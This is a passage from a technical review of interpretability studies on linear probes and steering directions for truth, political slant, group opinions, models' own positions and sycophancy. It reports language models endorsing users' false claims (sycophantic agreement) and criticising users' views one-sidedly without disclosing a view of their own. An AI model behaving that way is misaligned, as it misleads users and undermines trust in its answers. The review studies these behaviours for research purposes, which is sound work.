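A direction can also work in one context and fail in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the answer token to predict whether "Yes" or "No" was the correct answer to a question. They included prompts in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, so that the probe could not simply track the answer the user expected.

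They kept the probe fixed while they fed the model prewritten conversations. In one, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Afterward, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it ranked incorrect answers about chakras above correct ones. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect on questions about that topic.

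Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model has learned. When the model's role alternated between two sides of an argument about consciousness, the probe's ranking flipped back and forth. Science fiction stories on similar topics changed it much less.

Steering required a direction from before the answer, so they fitted another logistic probe at the token just before it to predict whether the answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction moved the model toward "Yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering moved it toward "No". On the consciousness questions, steering worked the same way with and without the conversation.

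Only the context changed, so this shows clearly that context can reverse the effect of steering. However, a direction that predicts "Yes" before an answer differs from one that tracks whether a finished answer is correct. The researchers note that the steering experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model uses the representation that flipped.

### Why the mean difference wins in some studies and loses in others

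Only some of these experiments used the mean difference. The table compares them with Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiment.

| Study | The two classes | How the researchers set the dose | Outcome | Effect of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | True and false statements | Equal change in each probe's own score | "TRUE" against "FALSE" | Mostly the strongest |
| Sadeghi and Becker | True and false answers | Equal side effects | True answer against the likeliest false one | Strongest or nearly so |
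| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | True and false statements | Standard deviations of each probe's own scores | Correct word against random tokens | Weakest |
| Galeone and colleagues | Invented and real names | Multiples of a vector of length 1 | Refusals | Backward |

The published controls give the most support to two explanations: the size of the push and what the two classes of text really contrast.

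Marks and Tegmark's way of setting the dose favored the mean difference. For a probe with direction w, it gives a push of length

‖δ‖ · cos(w, δ),

where δ is the mean difference. No other direction can therefore get as long a push as δ itself. Suppose that a logistic probe has a cosine of 0.4 with δ and that later layers respond only to the part of a push that lies along δ. At equal length, the probe would have 40% of the mean difference's effect. With a push only 40% as long, it would have 16%. For city locations in the 13B model, the measured ratios were 17% and 21%. Unequal doses could thus account for much of that gap, though a cosine of 0.4 is only an assumption here.

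Dose doesn't explain why the mean difference also steered better than the best truth probe for Sadeghi and Becker, who held side effects equal.

In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiment, the dose may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. Tripling the dose multiplied the effect of the mean difference by 2.3, but the effects of the other directions by only 1.2 to 1.3. The other effects seem to have been leveling off while that of the mean difference was still growing, as one would expect if its dose had been too small. The mean-difference probe also corrects for covariance when it scores statements, so the spread used to set its dose doesn't measure variation along δ.

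TTPD finds its truth direction by least squares, which for two classes gives the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore found that something close to the discriminant steered much better than the mean difference, the reverse of Sadeghi and Becker's result. Both directions came from the same true and false statements, and the researchers judged them by the same outcome, so neither the statements nor the outcome measure can explain the difference by itself. The remaining possible explanations are the dose and how each direction behaves at the position where the researchers applied it.

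The position at which the direction is added could well matter. A mean difference from completed statements is computed on claims that are already true or false, but "The city of Riga is located in" is not yet a complete claim. If a truth direction mainly describes earlier text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account suggests, steering with it may have a larger effect after a statement than before its last word. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's results, but neither they nor Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered with the same mean difference at both positions.

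Marks and Tegmark provide better evidence that the contrast between the classes matters, because they varied the texts while keeping the model and outcome the same. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones cut the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model but hardly changed it in the 70B model. They called the drop surprising, but their plots suggest a cause. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so the two mean differences would largely cancel when averaged, whereas in the 70B model the statements separated in the same direction. The choice of texts can therefore change both the direction and the length of the mean difference.

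The contrast between the classes is also the most likely reason Galeone and colleagues found a backward effect. Their classes separated real names from invented ones, but the model behaved similarly on both, since it made up answers to most questions about invented names. The average hidden state for invented names therefore came mostly from prompts that the model went on to answer. In the PopQA experiment, Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" class consisted mostly of questions on which the models had already abstained, and steering toward it increased abstentions. The two experiments also differ in their models, prompts and steering strengths, so this explanation is a reasonable inference rather than a controlled result.

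Context could change the effect of any steering direction, but the evidence that it can reverse the effect comes from a logistic probe that predicts "Yes". This evidence isn't enough to explain why the mean difference did better in one study than in another.

A fairly simple missing experiment could help explain Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's ranking. Researchers could fit the mean difference, a logistic probe and sAwMIL on the same statements, scale each push to produce the same KL divergence on unrelated text, and apply it both before the answer and after the completed statement. If the mean difference no longer did worse once side effects were equal, push strength would explain the ranking. If it outperformed the other methods after the statement but did worse before the answer, position would be the better explanation.

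## Opinion directions and their effect on advice and survey answers

Questions such as whether governments should cancel student debt have no agreed correct answer, so researchers cannot judge steering on them by whether it improves accuracy. Researchers also have to specify whose opinion they mean, because a language model can write a speech for a senator who favors cancellation, estimate how many young Democrats favor it, and recommend against it when a user asks for advice. Studying each of these behaviors requires different labels, and a direction found with one kind of label may have little effect on the other behaviors.

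| Kind of opinion | Label | What the probe predicts | What the intervention should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A political perspective | A politician's votes or party | The leaning of a speaker or text | The slant of the text the model writes |
| A group's opinion | The group's survey answers | The share of the group that chose each answer | The answers the model gives for that group |
| The model's own position | The side the model picks when it has to choose | Whether a request agrees with that pick | The side that the model's replies support |

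### A political perspective

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three 7-billion-parameter models begin a statement by each of 552 US politicians. They then fitted probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each probe used the activations of a single attention head rather than the whole hidden state. Attention heads work in parallel within a layer's attention step, and each model has 1,024 of them across its layers.

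For politicians left out of the fitting, the best head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15. More flexible probes did no better than linear ones.

Since the prompts contained little besides a name, the models might have memorized the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes to prompts that named one of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The models may have learned the outlets' reputations too, but the probes at least detected something broader than voting scores.

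To steer the models, the researchers added the probes' weights to the outputs of the most predictive attention heads while the models wrote about nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample of 21 texts. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama-2-7B, 0.40 in Mistral-7B and 0.38 in Vicuna-7B. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. Steering in opposite directions shifted the slant in opposite directions, which general disruption of the models would not explain. Stronger steering than this did disrupt the models, leaving fewer than 40% of the texts coherent.

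Attention heads that predicted ideology were not always useful for steering. In Llama-2-7B, such heads appeared in both layers 1–21 and layers 22–32. Steering the earlier group gave a correlation of 0.54 between steering strength and slant, while steering the later group gave −0.02. Ideology could still be read from the later heads, but changing them had little effect, as with the truthfulness probe at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

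*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used a different label, the author's party, for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the author's party, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 64.4% of the time, while a probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.935. Part of this gap may come from a misplaced answer threshold, which would lower accuracy but not AUROC.

The mean difference between Republican and Democratic tweets had an AUROC of only 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, and a probe can outperform the mean difference by this much by cancelling noise, even if the classes differ along only one direction.

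Tam steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 political prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Some texts included invented quotations attributed to real politicians and commentators, usually from the matching political camp. Steering also changed answers to less political questions. When asked where to move in the United States, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when steered right. Its advice about cars and home energy did not change in a clearly partisan way.

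Tam's examples are good evidence that this direction can change the slant of a text, but only weak evidence that it contains all of the model's partisanship. Tam does not count how often steering worked, and some of the examples don't fit. Steering either way along the direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, and removing the direction gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative attack on Medicare for All.

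A single left–right axis may also combine positions that do not necessarily go together, since a party can favor both strict policing and generous welfare. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. They then compared three ways of finding a direction in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

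| Method | Average accuracy, lowest to highest of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 92–96% |
| Mean difference | 64–92% |
| Main axis of variation among paired differences | 50–84% |

The accuracies are averages over the four kinds of issue, each at its best layer. The logistic probes also worked on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias questionnaire, where a probe fitted on a single left–right axis did worse. GPT-4o wrote all of the original statements, so testing on other sources helps check whether the probes had only learned how it writes for each side.

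The least accurate method used the main axis of variation as the direction and averaged only 54% accuracy in Mistral-7B. Steering along that axis still made a reply about inherited wealth more critical or more favorable, depending on the sign. The low accuracy may reflect a badly placed boundary, since the researchers classified statements by the sign of their projection onto the direction and fitted no offset. AUROC would show whether the boundary is the problem, because it doesn't depend on where the boundary is placed. The steering evidence is a few example replies, which is enough to show that these directions can work but not how often they do.

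In one of those examples, steering changed the answer decoded from the middle layers but not the final answer. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about raising taxes on the rich and steered it toward the political right in layers 15–25. When they applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states at successive layers, "negative" became a likely answer. In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. A researcher would have had to check both the middle layers and the final answer to see this.

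### A neutral model on the Republican side of a boundary

A probe for political perspective has a boundary between left and right, but the side on which a model's hidden states fall can misrepresent the model's own leaning. Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), shows why. It applies the direction from the tweets to 84 short prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be", in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training.

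| Text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets, post-trained model | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets, post-trained model | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| 84 prompts, post-trained model | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The probe scored the post-trained model's response to these prompts as more Republican than the average Republican tweet, yet the model wrote balanced text for all 84 prompts. Tam broke down the average score and found that 68% of it came from a constant that was the same for every prompt. The boundary classified tweets well, but its zero point had no political meaning for other text.

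Kim and colleagues' results contain a similar mismatch. The average probe score for essays written without steering was slightly conservative in all three models, but GPT-4o rated the models' unsteered statements as liberal on average. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that differences between scores are more reliable than the sign of any one score.

The base model continued many of the 84 prompts in a partisan voice, sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative. After post-training, the scores varied less than a third as much. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Five features that responded to recognizable partisan content in tweets were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one.

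Tam concludes that post-training cut the causal path from the partisan direction to the output, and reports that steering individual features supports this. The conclusion seems too strong. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the same post-trained model along the whole direction changed its text, so the model's later layers still respond to that direction. The smaller spread of scores suggests instead that ordinary prompts no longer move the hidden state far enough along the direction to produce partisan text.

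A perspective direction can also change answers that look like the model's own opinions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered 256 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B while the model took the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The answers moved toward the chosen ideology under all 11 wordings of the prompt. This does not show which answers the model would give without steering, or why, because steering toward a conservative voice would have the same effect whether or not the model had a position of its own.

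### What a group thinks

Probes for a group's opinion predict the distribution of the group's survey answers. A model can represent this distribution well without favoring any answer.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, fitted such probes for 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions matched the real distributions 52–66% better than the models' own outputs did. Their performance was close to that of fine-tuning, with almost 300 times less computation. The information appeared rapidly in the middle layers. The researchers traced the gap between probe and output to the unembedding matrix, which would mean that the information reaches the last layer but the matrix converts it poorly into output.

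The probe has an advantage, however, because it learns from real survey answers, and some of what it learns may have nothing to do with groups. If most people in every group agree with a statement, a probe that predicts agreement will beat a model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers, even if the probe ignores which group the prompt names.

Robbani tested this possibility in Mistral-7B, using groups defined by two traits. He compared three predictions by their distance from the survey, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the response scale to match the distribution of survey answers. These are the results for groups defined by age and party.

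| Prediction | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.211 |
| Average real answers of the other groups | 0.133 |

The probe's predictions were 30% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were, which qualitatively agrees with Jahanparast and colleagues' result. But the average of the other groups' survey answers, which contains no information about the group being predicted, was closer still. Robbani also ranked the groups on each question by the probe's predictions and by the model's answers, and compared each ranking with the survey's. The correlation was between 0.02 and 0.07 for a probe on all the heads of layer 11, and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's answers. Sampling noise in the survey limited the possible correlation to about 0.8. The probe's advantage therefore came from information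 about how people in general answer a question, and the model's answers contained at least as much information about how groups differ.

This result does not refute the 52–66% figure, because it covers different groups, formed in a different way. But it means the figure alone is not enough to judge how much the models know about any particular group. That would require a comparison with predictions that ignore the group.

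Jahanparast and colleagues tested for group information more directly with steering experiments. They used sparse autoencoders on the attention heads and found features selective for particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers closer to or further from a given group's answers. A general improvement in predicting survey answers would not have this effect, so the features carry information about groups that later layers can use.

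Robbani's interventions suggest that this information normally has little influence. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved Mistral-7B's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and those of a post-trained version by 3.9%. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's predictions differed by 1.7.

Robbani then copied the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, at the token that names the identity. After correcting for the number of tests, only one result remained significant, at layer 11 for groups defined by race and political ideology. The copy achieved 42% of the effect of changing the identity in the prompt, but that effect was only about 0.018, compared with a typical prediction error of 0.37. Copying the output of a single head whose arrangement of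 groups matched the survey well did not help. For groups defined by race and religion, it moved the answers the wrong way in all 12 pairs.

The two sets of steering results are compatible. Jahanparast and colleagues show that changing group features can change the answers, whereas Robbani measures how much the answers respond to the differences that ordinary prompts produce. Someone who wants to simulate a survey with unmodified prompts needs the second kind of evidence, but Robbani's causal tests cover only one model.

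### The side the model itself takes

Neither kind of probe so far shows which side a model would take. Pradhan and colleagues tested whether their six models' forced choices on 220 contested questions predicted how the models behaved in other conversations. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI systems.

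The researchers presented each question in four ways, always in a new conversation:

- In the forced choice, the model saw both sides and had to pick one.
- In advocacy, the user asked for the strongest argument for a given side.
- In the hypothetical, the user had been asked the question, leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking it through.
- In advice, the user faced the decision in person, again with a stated leaning.

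Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4 according to which side it supported. Pradhan and colleagues set the sign so that positive scores favor the model's own pick. Each question then has two scores, S_with for the reply to a user who leans toward the model's side and S_against for the reply to a user who leans the other way. From these they computed

own influence = (S_with + S_against) / 2

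ask influence = (S_with − S_against) / 2.

Grok 4.6, for example, sided against canceling student debt. Its replies scored 4 whichever way the user leaned, so its own influence was 4 and its ask influence was 0. A model that fully supported whichever side the user favored would score 4 and −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. If both replies are neutral, both measures are 0.

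On public policy, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength in advocacy. The average ask influence was 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. The models differed much more from one another in the hypothetical.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
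| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

The models pushed their own side least on public policy and most on moral dilemmas. When the user faced the decision personally, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same.

In the hypothetical, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own pick and in 16% when it matched. They seldom told the user they had a view, and in 85% of all these critical replies they presented no view as their own.

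These figures also show that a model's forced choices predict which users it criticizes in a separate conversation where it is free to stay neutral. This helps answer Tam's objection that questionnaires may find a political leaning in models only because they rule out a balanced answer. The objection could well hold for some picks, particularly the weak ones that Claude Sonnet 5 made on public policy. But picks that were only a product of the format should not predict the criticism, so they capture something that carries over to other conversations, even if "position" suggests more conviction than some models have.

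### Reading and reversing the model's agreement

Pradhan and colleagues could examine hidden states only in the three open models, Ministral, Muse and Qwen. Their probes separate requests that match the model's pick from requests that conflict with it, so the probes detect whether the model agrees with the side in the request, not whether that side is left or right.

The probe reached an accuracy of 0.88 for Ministral on public policy, against a baseline of 0.53. The researchers kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, so this accuracy does not come from remembering questions. Probes fitted on one kind of request also worked on the others and pointed in similar directions. Probes fitted on some subject areas also worked on the remaining one, but the directions differed between subject areas, so there may be no single agreement direction for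 all subjects.

To steer, the researchers used the mean difference between requests that the model agreed with and requests that it disagreed with. At two layers, they added

−y · kΔ · u

to every hidden state, in the prompt and in the reply. Here u is the mean difference scaled to length 1, Δ is the distance between the two averages, and k is the dose. The label y is 1 if the model agrees with the request and −1 if it disagrees, so the push always goes against the model's own side.

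Suppose the average value along u is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, so Δ = 2. At the full dose, k = 3, one push moves a typical disagreement from −1 to 5 and a typical agreement from 1 to −5. The model should now support users it would have opposed, and vice versa, so in both cases the reply moves away from the model's own pick.

In the hypothetical, Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favor of its own side to −1.76 against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. At half the steering strength, all three models' scores fell in between. Steering in a random direction at the same strength had no effect, except for a small shift in Qwen in the opposite direction. On moral questions, when the researchers steered only the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user, the replies moved toward the user's side without overshooting.

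The doses were large. In the example, a push of 2 would make an average disagreement look like an average agreement, and even the half dose is 1.5 times that. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of naturally occurring differences. The full dose also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded. At half the dose, 96% of its replies were usable and moved the same way, so those results are better evidence for Ministral.

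Removing the direction did not visibly change the replies. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to other copies of the signal, a possibility in most removal experiments. But this result is more informative than most, because they chose the two layers where removal most reduced a probe's ability to read agreement later in the network. Either the signal that remained was enough to produce the same replies, or the replies depend on this direction less than the reversal suggests.

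What the direction represents is also uncertain. Pradhan and colleagues mention that the probe may partly track how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. A request that conflicts with the model's pick could also draw it away from that persona. Or the direction might represent agreeing with the user in general, in which case adding it would make the model more supportive without changing its position on student debt. Adding random directions cannot rule out these explanations, because a random direction is almost unrelated to persona or agreement.

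The researchers also estimated the effect of steering selectively, using the steered reply only if a probe predicted that the model disagreed with the user. For Qwen, the probe detected 70% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged 19% of the agreements. For Muse, the figures were 51% and 34%. These rates come from the data used to fit the probes, so the probes would probably do worse on new data.

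### Why the same signal matters for one request and not another

The agreement signal was readable in advocacy as well, yet the models argued for both sides about equally well. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let s be 1 if the model agrees with the side in the request and −1 if it disagrees, and suppose that the reply supports that side with strength

r + w · s.

The number r is how strongly the model follows the request, and w is how much weight it gives to its own agreement. For a user who leans toward the model's side, the score is r + w. For a user who leans the other way, the reply supports the opposite side with strength r − w, so the score is w − r. Putting these into the earlier formulas gives

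own influence = w

ask influence = r.

With r = 2 and w = 1, the scores are 3 and −1, and the model's position clearly affects its replies. With r = 4 and w = 0, they are 4 and −4, and the position has no effect. Since s is the same in both cases, a probe can read it equally well in each. Changing s changes the reply by w times as much, so it has no effect when w is zero. Whether a model uses a signal therefore depends on both the signal and the request. In the formula for small steering doses, this dependence appears in g, the direction in which behavior changes fastest, which differs between prompts.

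Pradhan and colleagues also tested this by steering advocacy, but only when the user asked for an argument against the model's own side. All three models kept arguing for the assigned side. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering made the model's internal state look more like agreement with the request. Any effect should have strengthened the arguments, which already scored close to the maximum, so a small but nonzero w would have given much the same result. Steering toward disagreement would be a better test, since it could lower the scores.

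The unsteered replies are more convincing evidence. The signal differed between requests to argue for and against the model's side, but this difference had almost no effect on the replies. Own influence in advocacy was 0.03 in Qwen, 0.07 in Ministral and 0.13 in Muse. Scores were near the maximum, which could hide small differences in strength but is unlikely to hide large ones.

Steering also affected Qwen's advocacy somewhat, raising the influence of the model's own side from 0.03 to 0.50. This figure averages two replies, and the researchers steered only one, so that reply must have moved about 0.9 points toward the model's own side. More agreement with the request should have moved it the other way. The large push may instead have weakened the arguments. Applying a random push of the same size to advocacy requests could test this.

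The reported steering results cover the hypothetical and advocacy, but not the requests in which the user has to make the decision. Own influence was about the same in those requests as in the hypothetical, so the simple model predicts that the same push would change the advice about as much as it changed answers to the hypothetical.

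## Agreeing with the user about facts and about opinions

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, the answer can depend on both the model's arithmetic and the user's claim. A contested question has no correct answer to weigh against the user's view, though the model may lean toward one side. Agreement with users is a good setting for comparing how models represent facts and opinions, because both can affect the same answer.

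*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model endorses a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. In genuine agreement, it endorses a true claim. Praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

### Why a probe for agreement is ambiguous

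Suppose the hidden state after a reply contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. The second is 1 if the reply is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

| User's claim | Model's reply | Kind of reply | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement | (1, 1) |
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) |
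| 18 − 12 = 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) |

The mean difference between agreement and disagreement is (2, 0), which gives sycophantic and genuine agreement the same score. If the data contain only false claims, as in many tests of sycophancy, the mean difference becomes (1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2). A probe fitted on such data could be detecting agreement, wrong answers or both.

### Separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement

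Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the user's claim and the reply independently. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that a model reliably answered correctly without a suggestion. For each behavior, they computed the difference between the mean hidden state at the end of replies that showed it and the mean at the end of all other replies.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25. After layer 30, they moved somewhat closer again. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

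The two-number example produces similar cosines without any special mechanism for sycophancy. Subtracting the average of the other three kinds of reply gives (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement and (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement, and the cosine between these directions is 0. If an early layer represents agreement but not yet correctness, both directions are (4/3, 0) and their cosine is 1. The results therefore fit a model that represents agreement in early layers and adds correctness in later ones. The hidden state is taken from the end of the reply, when the model has already processed the false answer and may represent its falsehood as it would for any other statement.

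To test whether the directions affect behavior separately, the researchers added each one while the model answered. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the behavior they steered, and the second is for the other behavior that changed most.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
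| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions. Before steering, the models agreed with almost all true claims and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement only upward and genuine agreement only downward. A single direction for general agreement would give much the same result, because steering it upward would mainly add agreement with false claims, and steering it downward would mainly remove agreement with true ones.

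A harder test based on TruthfulQA left more room for change. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2% with a true one. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points and with true ones by 0.2, or about 9% and 3% of their starting values. Steering toward genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with false ones by 0.9. The directions seem to have different but small effects.

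Steering could be clearly selective even without separate mechanisms. In the two-number example, adding (1, −1) pushes the model toward agreement and toward a wrong answer. Both changes favor endorsing the claim if it is false, but they cancel if it is true.

### A direction that reduces agreement in general

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used the simpler contrast between agreement and disagreement. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented a statement as the user's view, and asked whether the model agreed. He tested two opposing statements on each of 25 topics, in separate conversations, which helps distinguish deference from a stable preference. For example, when the user preferred books to movies, the model agreed in 90% of its replies, which might look sycophantic, but when the user preferred movies, it agreed in only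 16%.

Buchan then steered the model away from agreement at layer 8. The table shows how much agreement with each statement changed, relative to its starting rate.

| Type of topic | Statements A and B | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, no expected preference | Cats are better pets than dogs / the reverse | −92% | −75% |
| Opinion, training may favor a side | Remote work is better than office work / the reverse | −65% | −25% |
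| Common misconception | Goldfish have a three-second memory / a much longer one | −24% | −20% |
| Hard fact | The Earth is flat / round | Stayed near zero | −20% |

Steering made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, so the direction did not isolate sycophancy. A test with only false claims would not have revealed this effect.

Agreement with opinions was much easier to change than agreement with facts. On topics where the model had accepted both sides, agreement fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%. For correct factual statements, it fell by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. Buchan argues that the starting rates are too similar for the contrast to come simply from a difference in how far agreement could fall. However, rates this close to 100% are a poor measure of how far the answers are from the model's threshold. Log-odds of 3 and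 8 correspond to agreement rates of 95% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart in 20 trials. Subtracting 5 from both lowers the first rate to 12% but the second only to 95%. The same shift in log-odds could therefore explain much of the contrast, even if the model represents agreement in the same way in both cases.

The prompt also mattered. The next table shows agreement before and after steering at half the strength, for three opinion topics and three correct factual statements.

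| Prompt | Opinions | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

The casual prompt may have raised the log-odds of agreement for every statement, leaving correct facts further from the threshold than under the neutral prompt. This explanation fits the expert prompt less well, since with that prompt the model rarely agreed with opinions but still affirmed most facts after steering. The expert prompt may have strengthened the factual evidence instead. Each factual percentage comes from only about 30 replies.

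Buchan also reports that agreement with opinions and agreement with facts occupy different subspaces, although the steering direction overlaps about equally with both. The difference between the subspaces could reflect the topics of the prompts, because the examples of factual agreement are all on different topics from the opinion examples. The 54 factual examples also represent only six distinct prompts, since he took the hidden states before the model replied and repeating a prompt should give the same hidden state.

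The steering results are compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues. Contrasting agreement with disagreement gives a direction for general agreement, while separating the replies by correctness can give directions that combine agreement with truth or falsehood. Buchan also steered at an early layer, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of agreement. But he saw the same lack of specificity at layer 16, so depth may not fully explain it.

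### How a user's claim changes a factual answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers at which a user's view displaces the right answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's stated belief in a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, a figure that includes questions they would have answered incorrectly anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model.

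The researchers tracked the answer through Llama-3.1-8B by applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at each layer. When the user stated no belief, the correct option scored higher in the later layers. When the user stated a belief, the user's option began to rise relative to the correct one at about layer 16 and scored clearly higher by layer 19. The correct option never had a strong lead in that case, so "override" may be a misleading description.

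Wang and colleagues also found that the next-token probabilities with and without the user's belief diverged most in even later layers. They interpret this as a second stage, in which the model's representation changes more deeply. But they computed this divergence from the same kind of layer-by-layer predictions, so it may only show the different answers becoming more pronounced.

Their patching experiment replaced the activation at the layer with the greatest divergence, which they give as layer 32, Llama's last. Using the activation from the prompt without a belief lowered sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse replacement raised it to 47%. This confirms that late activations affect the answer, as one would expect at the layer that produces it, but it doesn't show where the influence of the user's claim begins.

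*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives better evidence on this point. It tests a two-step explanation, in which information about the user's preferred option reaches the last position of the prompt first, and then biases a later step that retrieves the answer. The experiment uses three versions of each question:

- The plain version contains only the question and its options, and the model answers correctly.
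- The opinion version adds the user's belief in a wrong option, and the model switches to that option.
- The label-swapped version contains no belief but exchanges the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the correct letter changes.

In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the last position's hidden state from the plain version into the label-swapped version restored the original letter only from layer 17 onward, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer there. Copying that state into the opinion version began to restore the correct answer earlier, around layer 12, so information about the user's belief must have reached the last position before the answer did.

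A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried much of this information. On questions chosen because the model had always switched its answer, replacing the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs from the plain version reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread over more heads. In Llama, mostly the same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Some of the others encoded the original correct answer and may have suppressed it.

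The early heads seem to carry a reference to the option the user chose rather than the answer itself. When researchers copied these heads' outputs into an unrelated question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as it did with the later answer-retrieval heads. A reference to the user's option would have little meaning in another prompt. This result also makes it unlikely that the user's claim acts simply by reversing a truth direction.

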